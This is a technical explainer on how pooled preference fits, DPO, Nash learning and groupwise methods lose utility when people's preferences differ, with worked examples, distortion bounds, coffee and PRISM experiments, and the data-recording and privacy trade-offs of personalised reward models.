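When a pooled fit ranks responses in the wrong order, people may lose very little or a great deal. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this loss with a ratio called distortion, which compares the trained policy with the best one a developer could have trained if they had known everyone's utilities.

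### What the ratio measures

In their model, each person values each response between 0 and 1 and chooses between responses by the Boltzmann rule, with the same β for everyone. Because the scale is fixed, β has a definite meaning. With β = 5, a person choosing between a response they value at 1 and one they value at 0 picks the worse one about once in 150 times.

A policy's average utility is the mean over all people and all the responses it generates. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that a developer who wants the highest total utility needs only the average of people's utilities to train the policy. A method's distortion is

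(best average utility of any allowed policy) / (average utility of the trained policy),

in the worst case over all populations, with unlimited answers. The allowed policies are those within a set KL divergence of the reference policy. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means that people get half of what they could have had.

The student-aid example fits this scale if we divide every gap by 10 and set β to 10, which leaves the choices unchanged. The majority then values the answer without the grant information at 0.1 and the answer with it at 0, while the minority values them at 0 and 1. The averages are 0.08 without the information and 0.20 with it, so the answer that the pooled fit ranks lower has 2.5 times the average value of the one it ranks higher.

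### The loss that no method can avoid

Suppose β = 5 and there are 100 possible responses. A minority of 19.9% of people value response A at 1 and every other response at 0. The rest value A at 0 and every other response at 0.1. A then wins half its comparisons with any other response, because the minority's strong preference for A balances the majority's weak preference against it. The other responses also tie with each other, since each person values them equally.

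Every question therefore looks like a coin toss, and the data would look the same if any other response were the special one. No method can find A except by luck. A is worth 0.199 on average and each other response 0.080, so a method that guesses gets about 0.081, and the ratio is 2.4. As the number of responses grows and the majority's preference gets weaker, the ratio approaches

(β/2)(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

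Gölz and colleagues proved that if each person answers one question, no method can guarantee a distortion below 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 or 5.00 at β = 10.

The formula reflects the fact that weak preferences affect the win rate more, relative to their size, than strong ones do. At β = 5, a utility gap of 0.1 raises a person's chance of choosing the better response from 50% to 62%, and a gap of 1 raises it to 99%, so a gap ten times as large has only about four times the effect. Per unit of utility, a very weak preference moves the win rate by β/4 and the strongest possible one moves it by σ(β) − 1/2. The bound is the first quantity divided by the second.

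The bound gets worse as answers become more reliable because mistakes are the only sign that a preference is mild, as in the student-aid example. If nobody makes mistakes, the bound is infinite.

A second answer from each person can reveal more if the data shows which answers came from the same person. In the example, suppose each person compares A with two different responses and makes independent mistakes. Then 31% of them choose A both times, whereas 25% would choose any other response twice. A method could find A from this difference. Even with two or more answers per person, the bound still applies to methods that almost never choose a response that loses to every other, including the pooled fit. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes results showing that two comparisons per person, or a choice of the best of three responses, are enough to recover the mixture of preferences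 in a population, given some assumptions about its structure.

### What the pooled fit can lose

As the penalty for leaving the reference policy approaches zero, a policy trained on a pooled fit comes to put all its probability on the response with the highest Borda count. Gölz and colleagues proved that, in this limit, the worst-case distortion is at least about β for large β, and at most the square of the unavoidable bound.

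| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | No method can guarantee less than | Worst case for the pooled fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 to 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 to 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 to 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 to 25.0 |

The pooled fit does worse than necessary because it scores each response by its results against whichever other responses are in the data. A simplified version of their example, with β = 5, shows this.

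| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% of people | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 9% of people | 1 | 0 | 0.06 |
| 80% of people | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |
| Average utility | 0.156 | 0.110 | 0.053 |

A beats B in 50.3% of comparisons and beats C in 53.4%, while C beats B in 51.2%. If 90% of the sampled responses are B, the ranking of A and C depends almost entirely on how each does against B. C therefore ranks first, even though its average utility is about a third of A's and A would win a direct vote.

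DPO has the same distortion as RLHF because, with the same λ and enough data, it produces exactly the policy RLHF would produce from the pooled reward. Gölz and colleagues show this equivalence for populations with mixed preferences.

### When the policy can't reach the best response

The penalty can make the loss much larger. Suppose again that β = 5, and that a team reuses comparisons in which nearly all the responses came from a stronger model. Call those responses C. The model in training can produce only A and B, each half the time.

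| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average utility | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

A beats B in 71% of direct comparisons. But the data contain hardly any of these, so the fit depends on how often A and B each beat C. B beats C 3.6% of the time, mostly because of the minority, and A beats C 3.2% of the time. The fitted reward is therefore 0.12 higher for B than for A. A policy trained with λ = 0.02 produces B 99.7% of the time, and its average utility is about 0.03, although 0.19 was possible.

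The ratio here is about 6, and it grows exponentially with β. At β = 10, with A worth 0.1 to the majority, a minority of one person in 5,000 is enough to put B ahead, even though A is worth about 500 times as much as B on average. But this requires that C make up more than 99.99% of the sampled responses and that the policy be practically unable to produce C. If the reference policy in the first example gave C even once in a million responses, training with λ = 0.02 would move nearly all the probability to C, which almost everyone likes best.

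In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026) confirmed that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the comparison data and the reference policy, not from RLHF itself. They studied a version of RLHF that clips extreme values of the fitted rewards before training the policy. In a representative range of penalties, its distortion grows roughly as β times B, where B is a limit on the log of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the reference policy. When the two distributions match, the distortion is of order β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. A plain-language summary of the paper describes the loss as moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. This gives teams a reason to collect comparisons of responses from the reference policy, and to be careful with comparisons that others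 collected from other models.

### Comparing each response only with its neighbours

Another kind of sampling can cause unlimited loss, even without a penalty. So far, the data drew the two responses in each pair independently. Now suppose that a team compares each new version of a response only with the previous version. Three equally large groups have β = 5 and these utilities:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
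|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Group 2 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.29 |
| Group 3 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Average | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

People prefer each version to the one before it, in 51%, 52% and 55% of comparisons, because two groups gain a little while the third loses everything it had. The fitted reward therefore rises at every step, while average utility falls. People would choose version 1 over version 4 in 56% of direct comparisons.

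Gölz and colleagues proved that such a chain can continue until the average utility is arbitrarily close to zero. The decline is slow, though, and three steps reduce it by only a fifth of its original value. A few comparisons between distant versions would show the problem if they carried enough weight in the fit. The same concern applies to public leaderboards that rank language models with a Bradley-Terry fit. Gölz and colleagues point out that one of these, Chatbot Arena, deliberately samples new and highly ranked models more often.

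### Nash learning: a game between two policies

Rémi Munos and colleagues introduced Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a preference model to predict, given two responses, how often people choose one over the other, instead of assigning scores to responses. It then treats training as a game in which two players each submit a policy. Each policy produces a response, and a player's payoff is the probability of winning the comparison minus the probability of losing it. The method looks for the policy that does best against its strongest opponent. In practice, the policy trains against versions of itself, and both players incur the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

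Both players follow the same rules, so each can always guarantee at least a tie. If one response beats every other, the solution without a penalty is to always give that response. In the example with B in 90% of the data, Nash learning would choose A. When majorities of equal size prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the solution is to give each response a third of the time. Voting theorists call such a solution a maximal lottery.

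Gölz and colleagues proved that the shortfall of a policy trained by Nash learning never exceeds the bound that no method can avoid. This holds for any reference policy, any penalty strength and any way of sampling pairs, as long as every pair is sometimes compared.

1. Let N be the Nash policy and S the allowed policy with the highest average utility. N wins at least half of its comparisons with S, since it does so against every allowed policy.
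2. Take a person who values N's response at u and S's response at v. Their chance of choosing N's response exceeds 1/2 by at most (β/4)u − (σ(β) − 1/2)v. If u is larger, this follows because the logistic curve lies below its tangent at zero. If v is larger, it follows because the curve lies below the straight line between its values at gaps of −1 and 0.
3. Average over people and responses. By step 1 the left-hand side is at least zero, so (σ(β) − 1/2) times S's average utility is at most β/4 times N's. Dividing gives the bound.

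A pooled fit has no guarantee like the one in step 1. In the same example, it chooses C, which wins only 46.6% of comparisons with A. The proof for the pooled fit has to use the average response in the data as an intermediate point and apply step 2 twice, which produces the square.

Nash learning's better guarantee doesn't mean it gives a better result for every population. With only two responses, Nash learning and the pooled fit both favour whichever wins more comparisons, so neither helps the students who need the grant information. Nash learning can also do worse than the pooled fit. In an example with β = 10 and the same minority, the majority values the answer without the information at 0.4 and the answer with it at 0.3, and everyone values a third, bad answer at 0. If the bad answer makes up 60% of the sampled responses and the other two 20% each, the pooled fit ranks the answer with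 the information first, because it beats the bad answer more often than the answer without it does. Nash learning still leaves the information out, which gives an average utility of 0.32 instead of 0.44.

*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) objects that training against a worst-case opponent is more pessimistic than training on a reward, and may not be the right goal for a generative model. Nash learning also remains sensitive to near-duplicates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* reports that exact copies of a response don't affect a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however close they are.

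### A guarantee for each group

Nash learning's guarantee applies to the average over the whole population, so some people may still lose a lot. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider systems that have some information about their users and can treat them differently. The developer names the groups in advance, and a person may belong to several. Each group's benchmark is the best single policy for that group.

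If the groups didn't overlap, the developer could run Nash learning separately in each. But if the groups include women and people over 45, a woman over 45 belongs to both and can get only one policy, and ten overlapping groups can produce over a thousand combinations of membership. Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), an algorithm by Brodkey and colleagues, keeps one probability distribution over responses and one weight for each group, and learns from one comparison per person.

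1. When a person arrives, the algorithm mixes the distributions of all their groups according to the weights.
2. It draws one response from this mixture and another at random from the rest, and asks the person to choose.
3. Each of the person's groups shifts its distribution towards the winner and away from the loser. A group gains weight if its own distribution scored better than the mixture.
4. The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds.

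With enough data, every group's distortion is at most the bound that Nash learning achieves for the whole population. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite response, and the penalty allows the policy to give it, that group's distortion approaches 1. It can even fall below 1, because the policy can treat members of a group differently depending on which other groups they belong to.

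The number of comparisons needed grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but even the smallest group must supply many. With four responses, six groups and 95% confidence, the theorem requires nearly 200,000 comparisons from a group to ensure that no fixed policy's win rate against the learned policy in that group exceeds its loss rate by more than 10 percentage points.

### The coffee experiment

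Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on data from a public tasting in which people rated four coffees from 1 to 5. They converted the ratings to utilities from 0 to 1 and set aside 375 people to help choose the groups. The other 3,369 formed six overlapping groups: everyone, people aged 45 and over, women, people with little or moderate coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home.

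The researchers trained on nine-tenths of the people and measured utility from the ratings of the rest, using 100 splits and 50 random seeds for each. Each person in the training set supplied one simulated comparison, in which the coffee they had rated higher always won and a coin toss settled ties. In every run, the researchers recorded the largest distortion among the six groups, then averaged these values over all runs. They repeated the experiment with mistakes that followed the Bradley-Terry model at β = 4.

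| Policy | No mistakes | β = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on groups (GLHF) | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Same for everyone (Nash learning) | 1.28 | 1.27 |
| Same for everyone (GLHF with one group) | 1.25 | 1.23 |
| Each coffee equally often, no training | 1.12 | 1.12 |

The reduction from 1.28 to 1.08 is well outside the margin of error. But serving the four coffees at random also beat Nash learning on this measure, so most of the difference comes from harm that a single trained policy does to some groups. For the whole population, Nash learning was almost perfect, with a distortion of 1.005. It moved towards the coffees that most people liked, at the expense of groups with other tastes.

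A second experiment used six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", two of them wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated the answers while role-playing 16 kinds of people. Worst-group distortion was 1.07 for GLHF, 1.36 for Nash learning and 1.74 for a random choice of answer. The experiment shows that the method can handle text, but because a model supplied the ratings, it doesn't show how people would have judged the answers.

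The experimental setup favours the groupwise method in some ways. The researchers chose several groups because their tastes differed from the population's, and they had already explored the coffee data before making the final choice. They didn't compare GLHF with other methods that use group membership. They also didn't test a pooled Bradley-Terry fit or DPO, so the results can't show how much the usual methods lose. The theorem can't explain the good results, because it guarantees nothing when people make no mistakes. Even at a finite β, its error term for the smallest group, which has about 435 people in the training data, would be about 2.6, while the largest possible margin is 1.

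### How much to read into a worst case

A team can roughly estimate β when responses are valued on a scale from 0 to 1. At the typical agreement rate, equally noisy annotators pick the better response 84% of the time. If the responses in a typical pair differ by a third of the full range, β is about 5 and the unavoidable bound is about 2.5. If they differ by only a tenth, β is about 17 and the bound is about 8. Gölz and colleagues give the example of someone who picks their least favourite possible response over their favourite 1% of the time. This gives a β of 4.6 and a bound of 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable for a worst case.

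These numbers are upper limits, and the actual loss can be much smaller. The worst cases require a minority of a particular size with a particular strength of preference, and some also require a very lopsided sample of responses. In the coffee data without mistakes, the bound was infinite, but Nash learning lost only 0.5%. Shirali and colleagues found that Borda count and average reward agreed on most survey questions, which also suggests that large losses are uncommon, though the groups they studied may have been too similar for large losses to appear.

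The theory also leaves out some sources of loss. It treats each prompt separately and assumes unlimited comparisons of every pair of responses, so it doesn't cover a reward model's errors on new prompts. It lets people want different things but still assumes, as the single-teacher assumption does, that β is the same for every person and every question.

The distortion ratio depends on what counts as zero utility. Suppose a group's average rating is 3.4 with its best policy and 2.875 with the learned one. The distortion is 1.28 if the lowest rating, 1, counts as zero, and 1.18 if zero is one step below that. Brodkey and colleagues acknowledge this, and also acknowledge that they treat a step on the scale as equally valuable to everyone.

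A team can run the same kind of test on its own system by asking a few hundred people to rate the same responses to a sample of prompts. It could then measure the actual loss by comparing the policy's average rating with the best achievable average, both for everyone and for each group. It helps to report the difference in rating points as well as the ratio, because the difference doesn't depend on where the rating scale puts zero.

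## What to record about teachers, and how to train on it

The losses in the last section come from information that anonymous comparisons leave out. A team can recover some of it by recording which answers came from the same person, even with only two answers per person. It can recover more with an answer from every kind of teacher, or with each teacher's full history, but these records are harder to collect.

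### What anonymous answers can't show

In the student-aid example, the answer with the grant information wins only 41.5% of comparisons, although including the information would raise average utility by 1.2. That answer would also win 41.5% of comparisons in a population where everybody prefers the answer without the information by 0.34, but there including it would lower average utility by the same amount. A method that uses only the comparisons must rank the answers the same way for both populations, so it ranks them wrongly for one.

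Siththaranjan and colleagues proved a result of this kind for teachers who make no mistakes, and Procaccia and colleagues extended it to the Bradley-Terry model. Shirali and colleagues proved it for any model in which the chance of choosing a response changes smoothly with the gap in reward. In one of their proofs, they replace an arbitrary population with one in which one person in a hundred holds the original views a hundred times as strongly and everyone else is indifferent. The average rewards stay the same, but nearly every answer becomes a coin toss. If the views are stronger still and the people who hold them rarer, the data look the same whatever the original population's ranking was, so no method can do better than guessing when the number of answers is fixed.

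The proof relies on allowing arbitrarily strong preferences. When everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, the distortion results show that the loss has an upper bound that depends on β. The theorem therefore rules out a guarantee, but a pooled fit may still rank most responses correctly.

### Adding a "no preference" button

Some useful records don't identify anyone. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) separates three quantities for each question: which way the crowd leans, how much people persistently differ, and how many answers come from people with no preference. Forced choices reveal only the first. If the grant answer wins 41.5% of comparisons, up to 83% of the answers could be random picks by people with no preference.

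A "no preference" button directly measures the share of people who have no preference. Measuring lasting differences between people requires the repeated questions described earlier. Saravanan and colleagues use both measurements in a rule. If many people have no preference, the system asks for more information or abstains. If few have no preference but people differ in a lasting way, it personalises. Otherwise, it treats the disagreement as noise.

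Applying the rule to single questions takes a lot of data. In the simulations, the measured quantities lay at least 0.13 from the thresholds that separate the three actions. With that margin, the theorem requires about 570 answers with the button, 9,000 repeated pairs and 36,000 ordinary answers to guarantee the right action on one question with 95% confidence. These bounds are very cautious. In the simulations, 512 ordinary answers and at most 64 of each other kind were enough to choose reliably. Few projects could collect even that many answers on every question, so it makes more sense to estimate the quantities for whole topics.

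Response time can also be recorded without identifying the teacher. People tend to answer faster when they strongly prefer one option, so response time could provide some information about the strength of a preference that the choice alone does not. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* cites two 2026 papers that use response times to estimate preferences, one of them specifically for people with different tastes.

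### Fitting a spread of scores

A team that already has an anonymous dataset can still look for signs of hidden disagreement. Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced in 2023, gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, a network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each response. The loss for an answer that chose a over b is

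−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A response that wins close to half its comparisons whatever it is up against gets a large s. The other version divides the range of scores into fixed levels and learns a probability for each.

r² is the variance of the mean scores divided by the sum of that variance and the average squared spread. It is 1 if the response alone determines the score, and it falls as unrecorded influences grow. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

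| Training data | r², mean and spread | r², fixed levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected, without labels, that the combined data mixed two goals. The two columns differ too much for a single r² threshold to work for both. A team can instead compare r² on the whole dataset with r² on its parts, such as topics or batches, using the same version throughout. A low r² doesn't show the cause, which could be conflicting tastes, careless teachers or unclear instructions.

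A system can also use the spread to be more cautious. Suppose a harmful answer has a mean of 1 and a spread of 3, because it does well on helpfulness and badly on harmlessness, and a safe answer has a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.5. Ranking by the mean puts the harmful answer first. The first percentile, the score that an answer exceeds 99% of the time, is −6.0 for the harmful answer and −0.7 for the safe one, so ranking by it puts the safe answer first.

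On jailbreak prompts, the ordinary reward model scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. The version with fixed levels did so 32.1% of the time when responses were ranked by mean score and 13.4% when they were ranked by the first percentile, so the whole improvement came from the more cautious ranking. With that ranking, its accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model. Switching from the mean to the first percentile helped the mean-and-spread version less, lowering its rate from 30.5% to 20.3%.

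Scoring responses by a low percentile penalises any response that divides people, whatever the reason, so it would also remove the grant information, which most students mildly dislike and a few badly need. If the team had recorded which goal each comparison served, it could have trained two reward models and decided openly how to combine them. Siththaranjan and colleagues mention this option but note that such information often goes unrecorded or can't be observed.

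### Linking two answers to one person

The smallest useful record of identity shows that the same person gave two particular answers. Shirali and colleagues use it to correct DPO. If m is the average gap in reward between two responses and V is the variance of that gap across people, the crowd's chance of choosing the better response is roughly

σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) · V,

where σ″ is the second derivative of the logistic function. It is negative when m is positive, so disagreement pulls the crowd's answers towards 50%. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term and therefore interprets disagreement as a smaller average gap. The corrected version includes it in the predicted probability and trains the policy as before.

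V has to be estimated from linked answers, because Shirali and colleagues proved that no method that minimises a sum of losses, one per anonymous answer, can estimate it in general. Their procedure has three steps.

1. Collect pairs of questions that the same person answered. The two questions can be different.
2. Train a model to predict the probability that one person chooses a given response on both.
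3. Give the model the same question twice. Its prediction estimates the average of p², where p is each person's probability of choosing the response. Reversing the order of the responses in one copy gives the average of p(1 − p), and adding the two gives the average of p. These averages determine the variance of p, and dividing it by the square of the logistic curve's slope at m converts it into V.

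Suppose half the teachers prefer A to B by 2 and the other half are indifferent, so the average gap is 1. A pooled fit gives 0.80, and the corrected fit gives 1.01. The approximation is worse when teachers disagree more. If half prefer A by 3 and half prefer B by 1, the average gap is again 1, but the pooled fit gives only 0.45. The teachers choose A 61.1% of the time, and no value of m makes the corrected formula match that exactly. It comes closest at a gap of 1.07, where it gives 59.4%, so the fact that this estimate is near the true average is partly luck.

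Shirali and colleagues tried the correction in a simulation with 40 prompts, 40 possible responses and three equally common types of user. Ordinary DPO favoured compromise responses in the middle, while the policy with the highest average utility favoured responses on either side. Corrected DPO favoured the same responses as that policy, and came even closer to it when the correction was stronger than the theory recommends. Their language-model experiment tested a different method, so we don't yet know how well the correction works on text. The second model also has to generalise from pairs of different questions to a question paired with itself, which is harder when each prompt appears only once.

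### An answer from every type

A type is a group of teachers who share a reward. If a team knows the types and gets one answer from each type on every pair, it can recover the average reward exactly, given enough data. Shirali and colleagues do this with a loss that uses only the pairs on which all types agree.

Return to the two equally common types who prefer A by 3 and B by 1.

| | Chance |
|---|---|
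| Both choose A | 25.6% |
| Both choose B | 3.5% |
| They disagree | 70.9% |

The first figure divided by the second is 7.39, or e². Under the Bradley-Terry model, each type's odds of choosing A are e raised to its reward gap, so multiplying the odds adds the gaps, which gives 3 − 1 = 2. Dividing this sum by the number of types gives the true average gap, 1. The loss for a unanimous choice is −log σ(n · h), where n is the number of types and h is the reward gap implied by the policy. With one type, this is the ordinary DPO loss.

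The same method removes the shrinkage that careless teachers cause. If one type has β = 4 and another guesses, but they share a reward, the estimate is the average β times the true gap, so doubling the true gap doubles the estimate. But if people within a type still differ, each type's answers are a pooled mixture, and the method only averages the types' pooled gaps.

With two types, discarding the pairs they disagree on loses little precision. From 1,000 pairs with these gaps, the estimate of the average gap has a standard error of about 0.09, compared with 0.08 if the team estimates each type's gap from all its answers. But with ten types, five preferring A by 3 and five preferring B by 1, all ten agree on only about one pair in 900.

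Shirali and colleagues proved that, with more than three types of teacher who follow the Bradley-Terry model, any loss that trains the policy directly and is sure to find the best one with enough data must ignore every disagreement. The theorem covers losses that depend on the responses only through their probabilities under the trained and reference policies. A team can use all the answers by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging their scores and using the average to relabel the comparisons for DPO, but this requires more training and storage.

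Shirali and colleagues tested this loss with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of user, and it improved both the reward model and DPO by about four percentage points. For each pair in the training data, they simulated the three types' choices repeatedly until all three agreed. Every pair therefore ended up with a usable label, and the comparison didn't account for the discarded answers. In the two-type example, this procedure would take about seven answers per label. Real teachers who disagree can't keep answering until they happen to agree, so a real project would lose those pairs.

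### Finding the types from people's histories

A team often doesn't know the types in advance, but it may know which answers came from the same person. A mixture model can then estimate the types and each person's likely type together. Expectation-maximization (EM) fits the model by starting with a guess at each type's reward. It then calculates how well each reward explains each person's answers, refits every reward with more weight on the people it explains best, and repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

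Suppose one type picks the thorough answer 84% of the time, an equally common second type picks the brief one 84% of the time, and a new teacher picks the thorough answer. The probability that this teacher belongs to the first type is 84%. If the teacher picks the thorough answer on three questions out of four, the probability rises to 96%. Each type's reward is then trained mostly on choices by the people who share it. Weighting teachers by reliability would instead treat a smaller type as poor judges.

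Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization With Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, combine EM with DPO to get one policy for each type. They also argue for what their subtitle calls "The Necessity of Ternary Preferences". Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, credit other researchers with a fuller version of the claim, that one can't identify the distribution of preferences from finite data with only pairwise answers, and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary.

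Full rankings can distinguish populations that look identical when each person compares only one pair. Suppose that in one population, half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A, while in another, all six possible rankings are equally common. Every pairwise comparison splits 50–50 in both populations. But if each person ranks all three responses, B is never the top choice in the first population and is the top choice a third of the time in the second.

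Linking each person's pairwise answers would also distinguish these two populations, because in the first, anyone who prefers A to B also prefers B to C. This fits the results in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, where two comparisons per person are enough if the mixture has a suitable structure. The impossibility result applies to mixtures without such structure. Shirali and colleagues add that EM is not guaranteed to find the right answer, and that identifying types requires further assumptions.

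Some teams may already have the rankings they need. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine responses at a time, then split each ranking into pairs. Storing the original ranking with a code for the annotator takes almost no extra effort and lets a team use these methods later.

### Personal rewards from shared parts

People may not fall into a few neat types. Low-rank methods instead give each person their own combination of a small number of shared rewards:

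r(t, y) = w₁(t) · φ₁(y) + … + w_K(t) · φ_K(y).

The functions φ are learned from everyone's answers and might score qualities such as brevity or warmth. Only the K weights are specific to teacher t. In LoRe, a 2025 method by Bose and colleagues, each person's weights are positive and add up to one, so two people with opposite tastes need two functions, one of which rewards what the other penalises.

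In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) allow negative weights and split each person's weights into a shared part and a personal deviation. Setting all the deviations to zero leaves a single reward for the whole population, so the team can measure how much the personal part contributes.

Modeling each person's deviations did not measurably improve predictions on real data. The tests used PRISM and Community Alignment, a dataset of about 15,000 people in five countries. On 200 people from Community Alignment, with a median of 225 comparisons each, the method predicted new choices about 3 percentage points better than the pretrained reward model it started from. Removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points, and restricting the test to people with at least 250 comparisons made no difference. On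 PRISM, a reward fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than a reward fitted to someone else.

A method that can't detect personal tastes would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues also tested the method on data with differences in taste built in. In one run with 60 simulated people who often wanted opposite things, personal rewards predicted 91% of choices correctly, compared with 52% for a single reward. Adding an artificial split in taste to PRISM's real responses raised accuracy from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences of the kind it models, but it could still miss weaker ones or tastes that change with the topic.

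*Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) presents VRF, a method that estimates a range of plausible weights on the shared rewards for each person and predicts less confidently when those rewards conflict. The paper reports a small gain on PRISM. PAL and VPL are earlier methods for personal rewards.

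| Method | PRISM | Simulated users with very diverse tastes |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for everyone | 60.1% | 90.4% |
| VPL | 59.2% | 86.6% |
| LoRe | 60.0% | 89.0% |
| PAL | 60.8% | 89.0% |
| VRF | 61.8% | 95.3% |

On PRISM, VRF beat a single reward by 1.7 points. But with the ordinary loss in place of its special one, its accuracy fell to 58.2%, below the single reward's. Some of the gain may therefore come from better training rather than from knowing who answered. Scoring each person's choices with another person's weights, as Eldagla and colleagues did, would separate the two effects.

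Much larger gains deserve suspicion. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code formatted chosen responses as ordinary text but kept brackets and quotation marks around rejected ones. A model could therefore identify the chosen response by its punctuation, and accuracy fell from about 98% to 59% once they corrected the error. LoRe's developers told them that this error explained why the published accuracies were higher than those Eldagla's team obtained.

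These results show that recording identities doesn't guarantee a better model. People may still want different things. In PRISM, each person judged replies to their own prompts, which makes differences between people hard to separate from differences between topics. Before deploying personal rewards, a team should check that each person's own reward does better on new questions than both the shared reward and a stranger's reward.

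### When one policy must serve everyone

If the system can't give different people different answers, someone has to decide how to combine their rewards. For example, a team that has learned the rewards of two groups may have to choose one response for both.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (80%) | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Minority (20%) | 0 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Average | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Lower of the two rewards | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
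| Largest loss compared with a group's favourite | 4 | 2.5 | 3 |

The average favours A. MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, maximises the reward of the worst-off group and would choose B.

Shirali and colleagues argue for averaging because the worst-off rule depends on zero points that comparisons don't fix. If we add 5 to all the minority's rewards, the lower reward becomes 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, so the rule switches to A. They prove that only a weighted sum avoids such switches among rules that combine the groups' rewards for each response separately. This also excludes Nash social welfare, which multiplies those rewards. Shirali and colleagues weight each person equally because any other choice would need a strong justification.

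One reply is to measure each group's loss relative to its own favourite response. Adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't affect this loss, and minimising the largest group loss selects B before and after the change. Chidambaram and colleagues use a worst-case rule of this kind to combine the policies for different types. The theorem doesn't apply to this kind of rule because it also uses the rewards of other responses, as Borda count does. However, adding a new response can change the ranking of the old ones if a group likes the new one best.

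A team could also set the zero point without using the data, for example by counting a refusal to answer as zero for everyone. The worst-off rule then has a clear meaning, though it can let a very small group decide the outcome. Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker may want to give disadvantaged people more weight, and they call the choice of rule a social and policy question. They also warn against treating the trained policy as a statement of what the population wants.

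Averaging still depends on the unit of each person's reward, which even complete histories can't determine, because answers depend only on the product of β and reward. Rescaling everyone's rewards to the same range would stop careful people from counting for more, but it would also erase real differences in how much people care. To keep those differences, the team needs other evidence, such as ratings of how much a bad answer would harm each person.

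If the system knows which groups a user belongs to and is allowed to respond differently to different groups, it can avoid part of this choice, and the groupwise guarantees described earlier apply.

### What the records cost

Most public datasets contain few answers per person. Lee and colleagues note that PRISM's participants had only 5.7 conversations on average. The variance correction can work with two answers per person because it estimates how a population varies rather than describing each member, but learning personal rewards requires more. When Eldagla and colleagues learned deviations for new users from five comparisons each, accuracy was 1.2 points lower than with the shared reward alone. With more comparisons the difference disappeared, but the personal rewards were never more accurate than the shared one.

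The shared reward beat the pretrained model by 2.9 points for people outside the training data, so it is a sensible starting point for new users. Lee and colleagues found that VRF helped new users even with one comparison each, beating PAL by 1.9 points. The best time to start personalising therefore depends on the method.

Low-rank rewards take far less storage than separate models. Eight weights per person take up 32 bytes at ordinary precision, or 32 megabytes for a million people, while a separate eight-billion-parameter reward model for each type of person takes about 16 gigabytes. VRF computed a new user's weights in 0.6 milliseconds, while methods that run a new optimisation for each user took 83 to 114 milliseconds. For a million users, that is about ten minutes compared with a day or more. Every method also needs time for a language model to process the user's comparisons.

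Personalised reward models such as PAL and LoRe also need labelled comparisons from each user and a separate model pass over every candidate response, as Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) point out in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. Their alternative reuses calculations the language model already made while writing the response, and learns from text that users wrote themselves. It matched the personalised reward models without any preference labels. But it learns to select responses whose wording resembles the user's own, and people don't always want an assistant to write as they do.

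Privacy risks rise with the amount of information a method links together. For the variance correction, a team can link two answers with a random code and delete the account name. Using known types may require recording sensitive facts such as income or politics. A full history can identify someone through the prompts alone, and fitted weights can reveal opinions that the person never stated. Teams can limit the risk by keeping the codes separate from account details and deleting the histories after fitting the rewards. Without the histories, though, nobody can later refit the rewards or check whether a person's preferences have changed.
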